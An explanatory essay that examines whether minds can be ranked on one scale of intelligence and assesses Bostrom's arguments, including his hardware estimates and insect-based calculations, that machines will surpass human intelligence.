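# Can intelligence be ranked on a single scale, and will machines surpass human intelligence?

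## What does it mean to rank minds on a single scale?

People often call one person, animal or machine more intelligent than another, as if intelligence were a quantity like height. Psychologists, biologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether it is. Their disagreement affects how to assess the philosopher Nick Bostrom's forecast, which he has defended since the 1990s, that machines will probably surpass biological minds. He conveys the size of the gap by comparing people with beetles and worms. Critics reply that mental abilities do not fall into a single order, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Much of the dispute depends on what each side means by intelligence and what sort of order it has in mind.

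### Intelligence and superintelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the single scale in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, but both sides can use their definition of intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information. The broader the range of goals and environments, the more *general* the intelligence. The definition does not require consciousness or any likeness to human thought. It also makes intelligence a matter of degree, since even a very simple thing that uses information can achieve some goals in some environments, and no finite thing could achieve every goal in every environment. The computer Deep Blue played chess superbly but could do nothing else. A self-driving car can get to city hall, but it cannot offer a legal move when someone holds a chessboard up to its camera.

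Bostrom's own usage is close to this. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) took intelligence to be skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is working out which actions will bring about a given result. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) used the word for a whole "panoply of cognitive capacities", including creativity, social intuition and wisdom. The two usages are compatible, but the first suggests something a mind has more or less of, while the second suggests a list of abilities. A list of how well one mind does at each of many kinds of task is an *ability profile*. A bat's profile has a very high entry for interpreting sonar, and a pocket calculator's has a very high entry for arithmetic and almost nothing else.

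In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people "in practically every field", from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. He left open whether it would be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and whether it would have experiences. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects and perform much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. On this definition, then, excelling in some fields does not make up for failing in others.

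Most later writers repeat the definition in Bostrom's 2014 book. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote it, a superintelligence is an intellect that performs far better than humans "in virtually all domains of interest". His 1998 definition compared it with the best human brains, which is on its face a higher bar. Elsewhere in the 2014 book, Bostrom writes of outperforming the best current minds across "many very general cognitive domains". The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) pointed out that Bostrom concedes this wording is vague. Wilks also saw that the definition has to refer to many domains, because computers have long beaten people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess, and nobody considers a calculator superintelligent.

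"Practically every field", "virtually all domains" and "many very general" domains are different thresholds, and it would matter a good deal which one a forecaster meant. But all of them are defined by the number of fields, not by an amount of some single thing. Bostrom's book also distinguishes several ways of being superintelligent, which the reading notes *Superintelligence 5* summarise. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is best at work that splits into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all.

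### The line and the ladder of nature

Beside these definitions stands a much simpler picture, in which minds sit along a line. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, compares the progress of AI to a train journey. Human-level machine intelligence is one stop, superhuman intelligence is the next, a short distance farther along the tracks, and the train will probably rush through "Humanville Station" without slowing down. Later in the book, in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he has a machine start far below the "human baseline", draw level with it, draw level with the whole of humanity combined, and end vastly beyond that. His 2012 paper likewise makes intelligence one axis of a graph and an agent's final goals the other, in order to argue that nearly any level of intelligence could go with nearly any goal. (That particular argument would survive if the one axis became fifty,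 because it needs only that goals vary independently of ability.)

Many writers besides Bostrom picture intelligence as a line. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, describes the usual graph as a line with a small animal at the low end and a genius at the high end, "almost as if intelligence were a sound level in decibels". A reader who accepts this line can easily imagine intelligence rising past the genius. The Intrinsic Perspective's *superintelligence is a free lunch* describes this way of thinking as assuming an even longer line, with rocks at one end and a god-like AI at the other. Writers who accept the line also disagree about how far apart to place a mouse, an ordinary person and Einstein.

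Kelly, who thinks the single scale is a myth, connects it with the much older ladder of nature, or *scala naturae*. Aristotle graded animals as higher or lower by traits such as whether they had blood and whether they bore live young. Medieval thinkers extended the ranking into a single chain from God through angels, humans, animals and plants to minerals. According to *Before Linnaeus and Darwin*, the Chinese naturalist Li Shizhen also arranged animals in order, from insects through fish, reptiles, birds and beasts to humans, which he described as going "from humble to noble".

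*From the scala naturae to the symbiogenetic and dynamic tree of life* (Kutschera, 2011) reproduces a popular eighteenth-century version of the ladder of nature by the Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet. It runs from minerals and earth at the bottom through plants, insects, reptiles and mammals to the orang-utan, one rung below man. Bonnet believed that species never change, so each kept its place on the ladder. In 1809, Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed that simple forms of life gradually turn into "higher" ones. Charles Darwin did most to replace the ladder with a branching tree. He sketched one in a notebook in 1837 and printed one in *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, though Kutschera notes that he continued to write of "higher" and "lower" forms.

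The idea of a ladder lasted longer in psychology. In *Consciousness reduced*, Jarrett (2020) describes how Darwin and his follower George Romanes tried to show that minds, like bodies, had evolved by small steps, and looked for living examples of the steps between animals and people. Romanes was reluctant to deny all intelligence even to rotifers, microscopic animals that he had watched fighting in a dish of water. Near the top of the scale, the two men placed people with intellectual disabilities, whom doctors then called "idiots", between apes and other humans. Darwin linked the same people to "savages", whom he also placed low on the scale. Jarrett considers this conception of the disabled mind a fabrication. If he is right, Darwin and Romanes made up an important step on the scale to fill a gap in their theory.

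Intelligence could still be ranked on a single scale even though the idea came from the discredited ladder of nature. Darwin's tree shows that species do not descend from one another in single file, but they can still be ranked by some traits, such as body mass. We need evidence, including the results of testing animals on many tasks, to tell whether intelligence can be ranked in the same way. The history of the ladder explains only why so many people have found the answer obvious.

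### Orders, scales and dominance

The dispute can be stated in terms of two kinds of mathematical order. In a *total order*, any item ranks above, below, or (as the term is used here) level with any other. Height puts people in a total order. In a *partial order*, some pairs have a ranking and others have none. In the order of ancestry, for example, a grandmother comes before her grandchildren, but two cousins have no ranking because neither is the other's ancestor. This does not mean they are tied. Both kinds of order are transitive, which means that if x ranks above y and y above z, then x ranks above z.

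Ability profiles have a natural partial order, in which one mind *dominates* another if it is at least as good at every task and better at some. If each mind is better than the other at some task, neither dominates, and they can't be ranked until somebody decides how much each task should count.

Scales also differ in how much their numbers mean. An *ordinal scale* gives only the order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because the winner may beat the runner-up by a tenth of a second while the runner-up beats third place by a minute. On an *interval scale*, equal gaps between numbers also represent equal differences in what is measured. In degrees Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 20 to 30. The two kinds of scale can be told apart by which changes to the numbers lose no information. An ordinal scale can be stretched or squeezed unevenly, provided the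 order stays the same. An interval scale allows only a change of zero point and unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

The difference matters for claims about the growth of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that a curve of exponentially growing intelligence needs intelligence on its vertical axis, and so presupposes that minds have a linear order. The curve also presupposes that distances along that axis are meaningful. If the axis is merely ordinal, we can stretch it at will and make the same rising curve look explosive, straight or nearly flat.

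So the statement that minds lie on a single scale may contain any of these claims:

1. Any two minds are comparable: one is more intelligent than the other, or they are equal. This is a total order.
2. The gaps between minds have sizes, so that it makes sense to call one gap ten times another. This needs at least an interval scale.
3. Some minds beat others at everything, or at nearly everything. This is dominance, or something close to it.

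The second claim implies the first, since numbers with meaningful gaps are already in order. The third can be true of a particular pair of minds even if most other pairs have no ranking. Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence require the third claim. The train and the "human baseline" suggest the first, and a phrase such as "vastly greater" suggests the second, at least if it refers to a distance along the line.

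### A worked example

Suppose there are only three abilities, each scored from 0 to 10, and three minds: A scores (9, 2, 5), B scores (5, 6, 6) and C scores (10, 7, 7). We can turn each mind's scores into one number by multiplying each score by a weight that expresses how much the ability counts, then adding the results. The weights sum to 1.

| Mind | First ability | Second ability | Third ability | Overall, equal weights | Overall, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
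|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5 | 5.33 | 6.8 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.67 | 5.4 |
| C | 10 | 7 | 7 | 8.0 | 8.8 |

B is ahead of A when the three abilities are weighted equally, but A is ahead when the first ability gets enough weight, even though B is better at the other two. If the second and third abilities count equally, A overtakes B once the weight on the first passes about 0.38, not far above the original one third. Anyone who says that A is more intelligent than B, or the reverse, has therefore chosen weights, knowingly or not. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the general point that for any formula for overall intelligence that yields a precise score, there will be another, about as plausible, that yields a very different one.

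C has the highest score in every column, so it ranks above both A and B under any positive weights. The order of A and B depends on the weights, so the first claim fails for this small population, but the third claim holds for C.

The second claim also fails, even where the order is secure. C ranks first under all the weightings, but the size of its lead depends on the weights. Under equal weights, C leads A by 2.67 points and B by 2.33, so B is its nearer rival. Under the other weights, it leads A by 2.0 and B by 3.4, so A is nearer.

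Adding up weighted scores also assumes that the scores for each ability form an interval scale. If the first test gives only an order, an examiner could relabel its top two results, 9 and 10, as 12 and 13 without changing anyone's rank on that test. But with the same equal weights as before, A's average would rise to 6.33 and pass B's 5.67. C would still dominate, because dominance depends only on who did better at each task.

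A single exception also breaks strict dominance. If we add a fourth ability at which B scores 4 and C scores 3, C no longer dominates B. Real minds can be compared on thousands of tasks, so there will nearly always be an exception. Kelly points out, for example, that a squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns. How much an exception matters again depends on the weights. If the first three abilities count equally, B overtakes C only when the fourth carries more than 70 per cent of the total. A mind that outperforms people in Bostrom's "virtually all domains" is in roughly C's new position. It ranks above people under most weightings, and below them only if most of the weight goes to the few things that people still do better.

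## Why does Bostrom expect machines to surpass biological minds?

Bostrom's case for machines that outdo people in virtually all domains starts from the physical make-up of brains and computers, so he can make it without measuring anybody's intelligence. He does not lay it out in numbered steps, but his writings between 1998 and 2014 support this reconstruction:

1. The human brain is a physical system that thinks by processing information.
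2. A machine could process information in every way that matters for intelligence.
3. Machine hardware and software have far higher limits than brains do.
4. People will keep improving machines.
5. Therefore, machines will probably come to exceed biological minds.

Premises 1 to 3 concern what brains are and what machines could be. Only premise 4 is a prediction about what people will do, and none of the steps includes a date. As late as 2009, Bostrom thought human-level AI might take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries.

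Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose suggested that the brain uses quantum states in tiny structures called microtubules for its higher thinking, which would challenge the first two premises. In his 1998 paper, Bostrom found this implausible and simply assumed it was false. His main support for premise 2 is that the brain is already an example of intelligent matter. If other methods failed, engineers could scan a brain slice by slice and reproduce its workings in software, which he calls *whole brain emulation*.

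Bostrom is also more confident because there are several possible routes to superintelligence. *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, lists the routes in Bostrom's 2014 book: AI, emulation, genetic enhancement, links between brains and machines, and large networks of people and computers. Bostrom writes that having many paths "should increase our confidence that we will eventually get there" (reproduced on organism.earth). This argument is reasonable for superintelligence in general, but it gives less support to the claim about machines, because genetic enhancement would produce smarter biological minds, and AI and emulation would both fail if premise 2 were false.

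In the 1998 paper, Bostrom based premise 4 on the financial and military benefits of AI. Each improvement brings such benefits, and he saw no natural point at which opponents could plausibly stop development. He expected people to build superior machines even without a guarantee of safety. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Ernest Davis disagreed that we have to accept this future. He would not have objected to rules that stopped AI research far short of human intelligence, similar in spirit to the guidelines biologists adopted for recombinant DNA. Premise 4 could therefore turn out to be false because people choose to stop the research.

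The argument also assumes that better parts produce better thinking, a step the list leaves out. Davis points out that processing speed, brain size and memory size are well defined, but that nobody knows how they relate to intelligence. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, suspected that AI might one day hit a "wall" because the difficulty of problems grows exponentially. If looking one move further ahead in a game doubles the work, for example, a machine with a million times the computing power can look only about 20 moves further ahead, so a vast advantage in hardware can produce only a modest one in performance. Bengio was making an informed guess, and no one has shown that most useful problems are like this.

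### The 1998 estimate of the brain's computing power

The 1998 paper tried to work out when computers would have enough raw power to match a human brain. Bostrom multiplied four rough figures:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses per neuron × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

Bostrom rounded the result to 10¹⁷ operations a second, counting each transmitted bit as one operation. He thought the true requirement could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together just to make a signal stand out from the noise, and a computer need not copy that redundancy.

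The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a lower figure by starting with the retina, because engineers had robot vision programs that could do its job of detecting edges. He worked out how much computing those programs needed to match the retina and scaled up to the whole brain, which gave 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 1,000 for each neuron. The scaling assumes that the rest of the brain is at least as inefficient as the retina. Bostrom thought it was probably more inefficient, since evolution has had longer to optimize a simple task like finding edges.

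In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Bostrom assumed that computing power would double every 12 or 18 months, and concluded that the best machines would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and his own between 2015 and 2024. (The 2015–2024 range fits the unrounded 2.5 × 10¹⁷, about 17.3 doublings above the 1997 record.) Leading AI laboratories might have to wait up to ten years longer for machines that powerful.

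The hardware arrived when Bostrom expected. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005, as Bostrom recorded in a postscript that October. IBM's Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018, and Fujitsu's Fugaku passed 2.5 × 10¹⁷ in 2020. By November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), the record was 2.198 × 10¹⁸, about 22 times Bostrom's rounded figure of 10¹⁷. These records count arithmetic on a standard benchmark, so they are only loosely comparable to "operations" in a brain.

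In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that because computing power was growing exponentially, underestimating the brain's computing power tenfold would delay his forecast by only three to five years. He also considered a much more detailed simulation that would model the ion channels of individual neurons. Simulating a whole brain this way would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. No supercomputer on the November 2026 list reaches that speed.

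Bostrom's forecast was weaker on software. He expected researchers to copy the brain's learning rules, and he argued that there might be only two or three of them. Part of his evidence was the flexibility of the cortex. When researchers rerouted the visual nerves of newborn ferrets into the part of the cortex that normally processes sound, that part became sensitive to visual features. People who lose their sight early can use the visual cortex to read Braille. If one patch of cortex can take over another's function, the patches probably did not each evolve a separate design, so engineers would have less to copy. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain by about 2012.

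In 2008, three years after the date of the lower hardware estimate, Bostrom wrote that no major breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred, and he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 per cent. The systems that eventually transformed the field learn through backpropagation, which adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors. The 1998 paper had called this method biologically unrealistic and said it worked well only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. Bostrom was right that large networks would learn most of their knowledge instead of having programmers enter it, but wrong about the learning rule they would use. His success with the hardware dates supports the part of premise 3 about raw computing power. It gives little support to the missing step from parts to thinking, because machines had computing power comparable to a brain's for years before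 anyone knew how to make them do what brains do.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's example of a *speed superintelligence*, the first of the three forms in his 2014 book, is a brain emulation running on fast hardware. In a passage that the blogger Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes from the book, an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. To the 10,000-fold mind, a friend's dropped teacup would seem to sink toward the carpet for several hours. (A fall of one metre takes 0.45 seconds, so an hour and a quarter would be nearer the mark.)

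A *collective superintelligence* can improve by adding members or by organising them better. Unlike his 1998 definition, Bostrom's 2014 book counts a group as superintelligent if its overall performance vastly outstrips that of any existing system across many very general domains. He adds that such a group need not be wise. The reading notes *Superintelligence 5* compare a faster mind with a larger group on the task of finding a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching together finish only a little sooner than one.

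Groups may also scale badly. In the discussion below those notes, a commenter called PhilGoetz reported that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. A researcher who had worked on graphene replied that the easy experiments run out, and that each one he published forced him to try something harder. PhilGoetz's counts come from lists of famous discoveries, which may reflect fame as much as output. On either explanation, though, discoveries do not increase in proportion to the number of minds working on them.

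*Quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", as Pablo and Leo put it in their wiki entry of the same name. Bostrom compares its advantage over human minds to the difference between people and other animals, or between people with and without a particular mental capacity. It is the hardest of the three forms to measure, because speed and group size can be expressed in numbers, but there is no unit for how much better one mind is than another.

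Bostrom grants that the three forms would suit different tasks, which he calls having different *direct reach*. But he considers their *indirect reach* the same, because any of them could eventually build the others. A very fast mind, for instance, could spend what felt like centuries designing a better one.

Of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, speed superintelligence is the easiest to rank against human intelligence. An emulation that does everything its human original does, only faster, is at least as good at every task and better at any task with a deadline. A quality superintelligence isn't guaranteed to match humans at every task, because a mind with a different design might lose some human abilities while gaining others.

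### Ten advantages of digital minds

Bostrom's book lists ten reasons why machines could surpass biological minds, five in hardware and five in software. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the list with his permission. The last column of the table below compares the list with the AI systems of 2026.

| Advantage | Bostrom's contrast with brains | Present in today's AI systems? |
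|---|---|---|
| Speed of elements | Neurons fire at up to about 200 Hz; processors run at about 2 GHz | Yes, in the chips |
| Internal communication | Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 m/s; light travels at 300,000,000 m/s | Yes |
| Number of elements | Just under 100 billion neurons, which must fit in a skull; computers can fill warehouses | Yes |
| Storage | Working memory holds four or five chunks; long-term memory, on one estimate, a billion bits | Yes |
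| Reliability, lifespan, sensors | Neurons are noisy, and brains tire and decay | Partly: chips do not tire, but the models still make mistakes |
| Editability | Experimenters can vary software more easily than living tissue | Partly: developers can retrain a model but understand little of its inner workings |
| Duplicability | Software copies quickly and exactly; a baby starts out knowing nothing | Yes |
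| Goal coordination | Identical copies could share one goal | Partly: copies share their training, which does not ensure that they work well together |
| Memory sharing | Copies could exchange memories as files | Partly |
| New modules and algorithms | A machine could have built-in support for, say, engineering, as people have for vision | Partly, mostly through separate tools such as calculators |

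Of the advantages Bostrom described, duplicability has come closest to his forecast. In 1998 he predicted that once one AI had mastered a field, others could load its "synaptic weight-matrix", the numbers that record what a network has learned, and immediately perform equally well. AI companies now train a model once, at great expense, and then run many copies of it. Memory sharing has advanced less. Bostrom imagined a billion copies pooling their memories every hour. Today's copies can exchange notes, but what one learns during a conversation does not usually change the weights of the others.

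The number of elements has also grown enormously. A Chinese news report by 翁 (2026), *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the AI computing power now in use equals more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. One H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that AI uses, ten times Moravec's figure for a brain. The total would match 150 million brains on Moravec's estimate, or 150,000 on Bostrom's rounded one. The thousandfold gap between these results is a reason not to treat either as a count of artificial minds.

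The most quoted comparison, between a neuron's 200 Hz and a processor's 2 GHz, is a ratio of ten million, but it compares parts that do different amounts of work per step. A neuron combines signals from thousands of synapses in one firing, while each circuit in a processor completes at most one small step per clock tick. The difference in speed matters most for work that has to happen in sequence. Bostrom estimates that anything the brain does in under a second can involve at most about a hundred sequential steps, while a processor completes two billion cycles in a second. The brain compensates by doing a great deal in parallel.

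Some of the ten advantages also conflict. Bostrom calculates how large a thinking system could be if a signal had to cross it and return within ten milliseconds. A brain could be only about 60 centimetres across, while an electronic system could be roughly 1,000 kilometres across, the size of a dwarf planet. But to a mind running a million times faster than ours, ten milliseconds would feel like nearly three hours. Such a mind would have to be small, or its distant parts would have to do most of their thinking without exchanging signals. Anders Sandberg (2018) makes the general point in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that the faster a computation runs, the closer together its parts must be.

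Sandberg, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, nevertheless supports premise 3. He estimates that today's switches are about 100,000 times slower than ordinary matter allows, since molecules begin to break apart only above roughly 10¹⁵ transitions a second. But he adds that signals already travel at or near the speed of light, so machines' advantage in communication can grow little except in the amount of data a link can carry.

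### Does running faster only save time?

Davis accepts that machines may become much faster but denies that this would make them superintelligent. "All that running faster does is to save you time", he writes. If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, then A can do anything that B can do if somebody is willing to wait ten times as long. Wilks also found it hard to connect speed itself with any advance in a program's intelligence, since enough processors working in parallel can always supply more of it. He thought a very large memory that could be searched efficiently might matter more.

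Wilks's point holds only for work that splits into parts. Sandberg gives the example of adding up a list of numbers. A single processor adds 1,024 numbers in about a thousand steps, but many processors can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. When calculating the paths of three bodies that attract one another, each step depends on the one before, so adding processors helps little compared with using faster ones.

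Davis is right about what A could do with unlimited time, but most goals have time limits. A forecast of tomorrow's weather is worthless if it takes a year to compute. Japan's earthquake warning system, another of Sandberg's examples, is useful because it can stop trains before the shaking reaches them. If intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals, then a mind that meets a deadline has achieved something that an otherwise identical but slower mind has not. The human lifespan is also a time limit, so nobody can make up for a slow brain by working for 10,000 years.

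Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, replies to Davis in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. He quotes a footnote in which Bostrom says that a speed-up of at least a millionfold is physically possible. Bensinger calculates that scientists who thought a million times faster than people would make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour, 2,700 years in a day and 250,000 years in three months.

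These figures assume that the work consists entirely of thinking. Much research also involves growing cells, building instruments or waiting for a patient to recover, and a faster mind does not hurry any of those. Bensinger concedes in a footnote that if a breakthrough needs a giant particle accelerator, the building work may limit progress more than the speed of thought. The effect is easy to calculate with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole task gains when only part of it speeds up. If outside steps take up a share *w* of the original time, and the rest runs *s* times faster, then

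overall speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

With *s* at one million, the results are:

| Share of the original time taken by outside steps | Overall speed-up | Average progress per hour, in human working time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 114 years |
| One part in a million | 500,000 | 57 years |
| 0.1 per cent | 1,000 | 42 days |
| 1 per cent | 100 | 4 days |
| 10 per cent | 10 | 10 hours |

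A project that spends just 1 per cent of its time on outside steps can never go more than 100 times faster, however quick the thinking becomes. At that limit, Bensinger's 115 years shrink to four days. In his 2009 essay, Bostrom called human brain power arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. That may be true today but stop being true soon after thinking speeds up, because something else then becomes the limit.

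The share of outside steps isn't fixed. A fast mind could plan its experiments better, run many of them at once, replace some with simulations and learn more from old data. The share also varies greatly between fields. It is close to zero in pure mathematics and much of programming, but large in medicine, where faster thinking doesn't shorten a five-year trial. Bensinger's figure could therefore be nearly right for proving theorems but far off for testing drugs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also predicts that AI will replace human research labour, but it forecasts a more modest speed-up, with decades of progress compressed into years or months. Thirty years of progress in three years would be a tenfold speed-up, and in four months a ninetyfold one. In the table, speed-ups in that range correspond to outside steps taking about 1 to 10 per cent of the time.

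Davis's objection doesn't rule out a hundredfold speed-up, and even that would be extraordinary. His stronger point is to ask whether a much faster and bigger machine would compare to us as we compare to mice, or only as an elephant compares to a mouse. Bensinger answers that the gaps Bostrom describes are far larger than any between mammals' brains. That is true of the hardware, but Davis was asking how much power a gap in hardware brings.

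### Bodies and bandwidth

Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, thinks that Bostrom overlooks a deeper difference between people and computers. People can think far more than they can say. In *Living Together* (2017), Lawrence defines an *embodiment factor*, the ratio of an intelligence's computing power to its communication bandwidth. For illustration, he assumes that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and can communicate 100 bits a second, which gives it a factor of 10¹³. A computer that performs 10¹⁰ operations a second and communicates 10⁹ bits a second has a factor of 10. The computer can pass on its results almost as fast as it produces them, whereas most of what a person works out stays "locked in".

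Lawrence suspects that this restriction shaped human intelligence. Because we cannot broadcast our states of mind, we have to guess at one another's, and our emotional and social abilities may have developed from this guessing. A machine without the restriction might never develop them. He also suggests that improving one facet of intelligence may worsen another, in which case no machine could beat people at everything. This would be a serious problem for Bostrom, because he counts social skills among the fields in which a superintelligence must excel.

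Two recent papers argue against tying intelligence to human circumstances. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) accepts that understanding human intelligence requires considering the body, but argues that a general notion of intelligence should cover agents with other bodies or none. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that a mind could in theory learn physical intuition without a body, although having one would make the learning much easier. Both papers use embodiment to mean having a body, so they only partly answer Lawrence's argument. A more direct answer is that if communicating at only 100 bits a second is what teaches a mind to read other people, engineers can train a machine under the same limit, or on the enormous written record of people coping with it. Lawrence gives a good reason to doubt that more computing power will automatically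 bring social skill, but a much weaker reason to think that machines cannot acquire it.

The communication advantage Bostrom describes holds between machines, but not between machines and people. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that links between machines can have far higher bandwidth than human language, and that much work remains on overcoming the communication barrier between machines and people. An AI that has to consult a person is limited by the bandwidth of human language. If it thinks a million times faster than that person, a ten-second reply will seem to it to take almost four months.

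## What do comparisons with insect brains show?

In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that the gap between a superintelligent AI and an ordinary person may be less like the gap between a scientific genius and an ordinary person than the gap between a person and a beetle or a worm. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who reviewed the book in 2015, agreed with a similar comparison, in which Einstein and the village idiot have fairly similar minds and both differ far more from a mouse or a bacterium.

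Insects also appear in two arguments about whether people can build such a machine. The first uses animal brains as evidence that the problem has a solution. The second uses the number of insect neurons in the world to estimate how much computation it would take to find that solution again by evolution. Either argument could be right even if comparison with a beetle is a poor way to measure the gap between human and machine intelligence.

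### Evolution as evidence that engineers can succeed

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote a comparison that Hans Moravec drew with the history of flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it. In the same way, Moravec thought, the intelligence that evolution has produced should make us confident of achieving the same "in short order". The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a tidier form:

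1. Evolution produced human intelligence, by mechanical and non-miraculous means.
2. If evolution can do that, then people can probably produce human-level AI before long.
3. Therefore, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

The comparison with flight establishes that intelligence is physically possible. It shows much less about how hard intelligence is to design, and the words "before long" depend on that. Shulman and Bostrom find two different arguments in Chalmers's second step. The first is that perhaps a blind process could find intelligence only because good designs are fairly common, in which case engineers should find one too, whatever method they use. The second is that perhaps engineers could run evolution itself on a computer, using *genetic algorithms*, programs that generate many candidate designs, test them, keep the best and vary those again. We can try to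 estimate how much computation this would take, and insects account for much of the total.

### The cost of replaying evolution

Testing candidates usually takes most of the computation in a genetic algorithm. To find out how intelligent a candidate brain is, the computer has to let it develop, learn and act. Shulman and Bostrom therefore estimate how many neurons a computer would have to simulate to match the testing that took place in natural evolution.

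They start with the roughly 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly about 100,000, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. To be on the safe side, they give every insect as many as a fruit fly:

10¹⁹ insects × 10⁵ neurons per insect = 10²⁴ neurons

They multiply by ten to include birds, reptiles, mammals and small aquatic crustaceans, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. Humans before agriculture account for less than a ten-millionth of this total, since there were fewer than ten million of them, with under 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

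The computer then has to get through a billion years of evolution, a little more than the history of nervous systems, in a single year. It must therefore run 10⁹ times faster than life. The remaining input is the number of operations needed to simulate one neuron for one second, which depends on how much detail the simulation includes. The paper's figures give these results:

| Type of simulation | Operations per neuron per second | Operations a second for the whole replay |
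|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple model neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Neurons with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | 1.2 billion to 12 billion | 1.2 × 10⁴³ to 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper figure agrees with the multiplication, but the lower one is a thousand times too small. It would require each neuron to need only one operation every 17 minutes. The least demanding kind of simulation needs up to a thousand times fewer operations than one with simple neurons. Applying that reduction twice gives exactly 10³¹, which may explain the error. Bostrom gave the same range in his 2014 book.

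The correction strengthens their conclusion. When they wrote, the best supercomputer performed 10¹⁶ operations a second, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. They said that even a century of progress at that rate would not close the gap. This was only just true for their own lower figure, which was 15 tenfold increases away, or about 100 years. Reaching the corrected figure would take 18, or about 120 years.

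Hardware has kept roughly to that pace since. The record of November 2026, about 2.2 × 10¹⁸, is 220 times higher than the one they cited, and it would have to increase by a further factor of 4.5 million billion to reach 10³⁴. If all the AI chips in the world worked on the replay together, at about 1.5 × 10²² operations a second, they would need about 670 billion years.

Shulman and Bostrom accordingly call a straightforward replay of evolution "severely out of reach". But an engineer would not have to copy evolution's inefficiencies. Natural selection is not directed at intelligence and often acts against it, because a cleverer brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. If most animals die young anyway, they have little time to benefit from learning. Much of evolution also involves other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always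 been lethal keep arising. A programmer could reward intelligence directly and set tests of gradually increasing difficulty.

The authors say this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A reduction of 25 would bring the 10³⁴ down to 10⁹, which a phone can handle, but a reduction of five would leave 10²⁹, and the project would be hopeless. More computation might also be needed, because the calculation covers only brains. Anyone who thinks that intelligence can evolve only in a realistic world has to simulate that world as well. Robots could use the real world instead, but they would have to live in real time, and the important steps might take millions of years.

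So the insect calculation rules out only the crudest way of evolving an AI. Engineers have since made a lot of progress without evolving one. The leading systems of 2026 learn largely from human writing, so they start with what evolved brains have already produced. Their success supports Moravec's confidence in engineers, but it reveals little about how hard intelligence was to evolve.

### The problem with reasoning from our own existence

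The more general argument, that intelligence cannot be very hard to find because a blind process found it, has a different weakness. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. In the other, this takes so much luck that only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both cases, anyone who considers the question will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet. This is an *observation selection effect*, meaning that we have the evidence only because we exist to collect it. We therefore may not be able to use it to tell the two possibilities apart.

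Flight does not have this problem. Insects, birds and bats each evolved flight separately, and people could have existed even if none of them had. Human intelligence has evolved only once that we know of, in our own lineage, where we were bound to find it.

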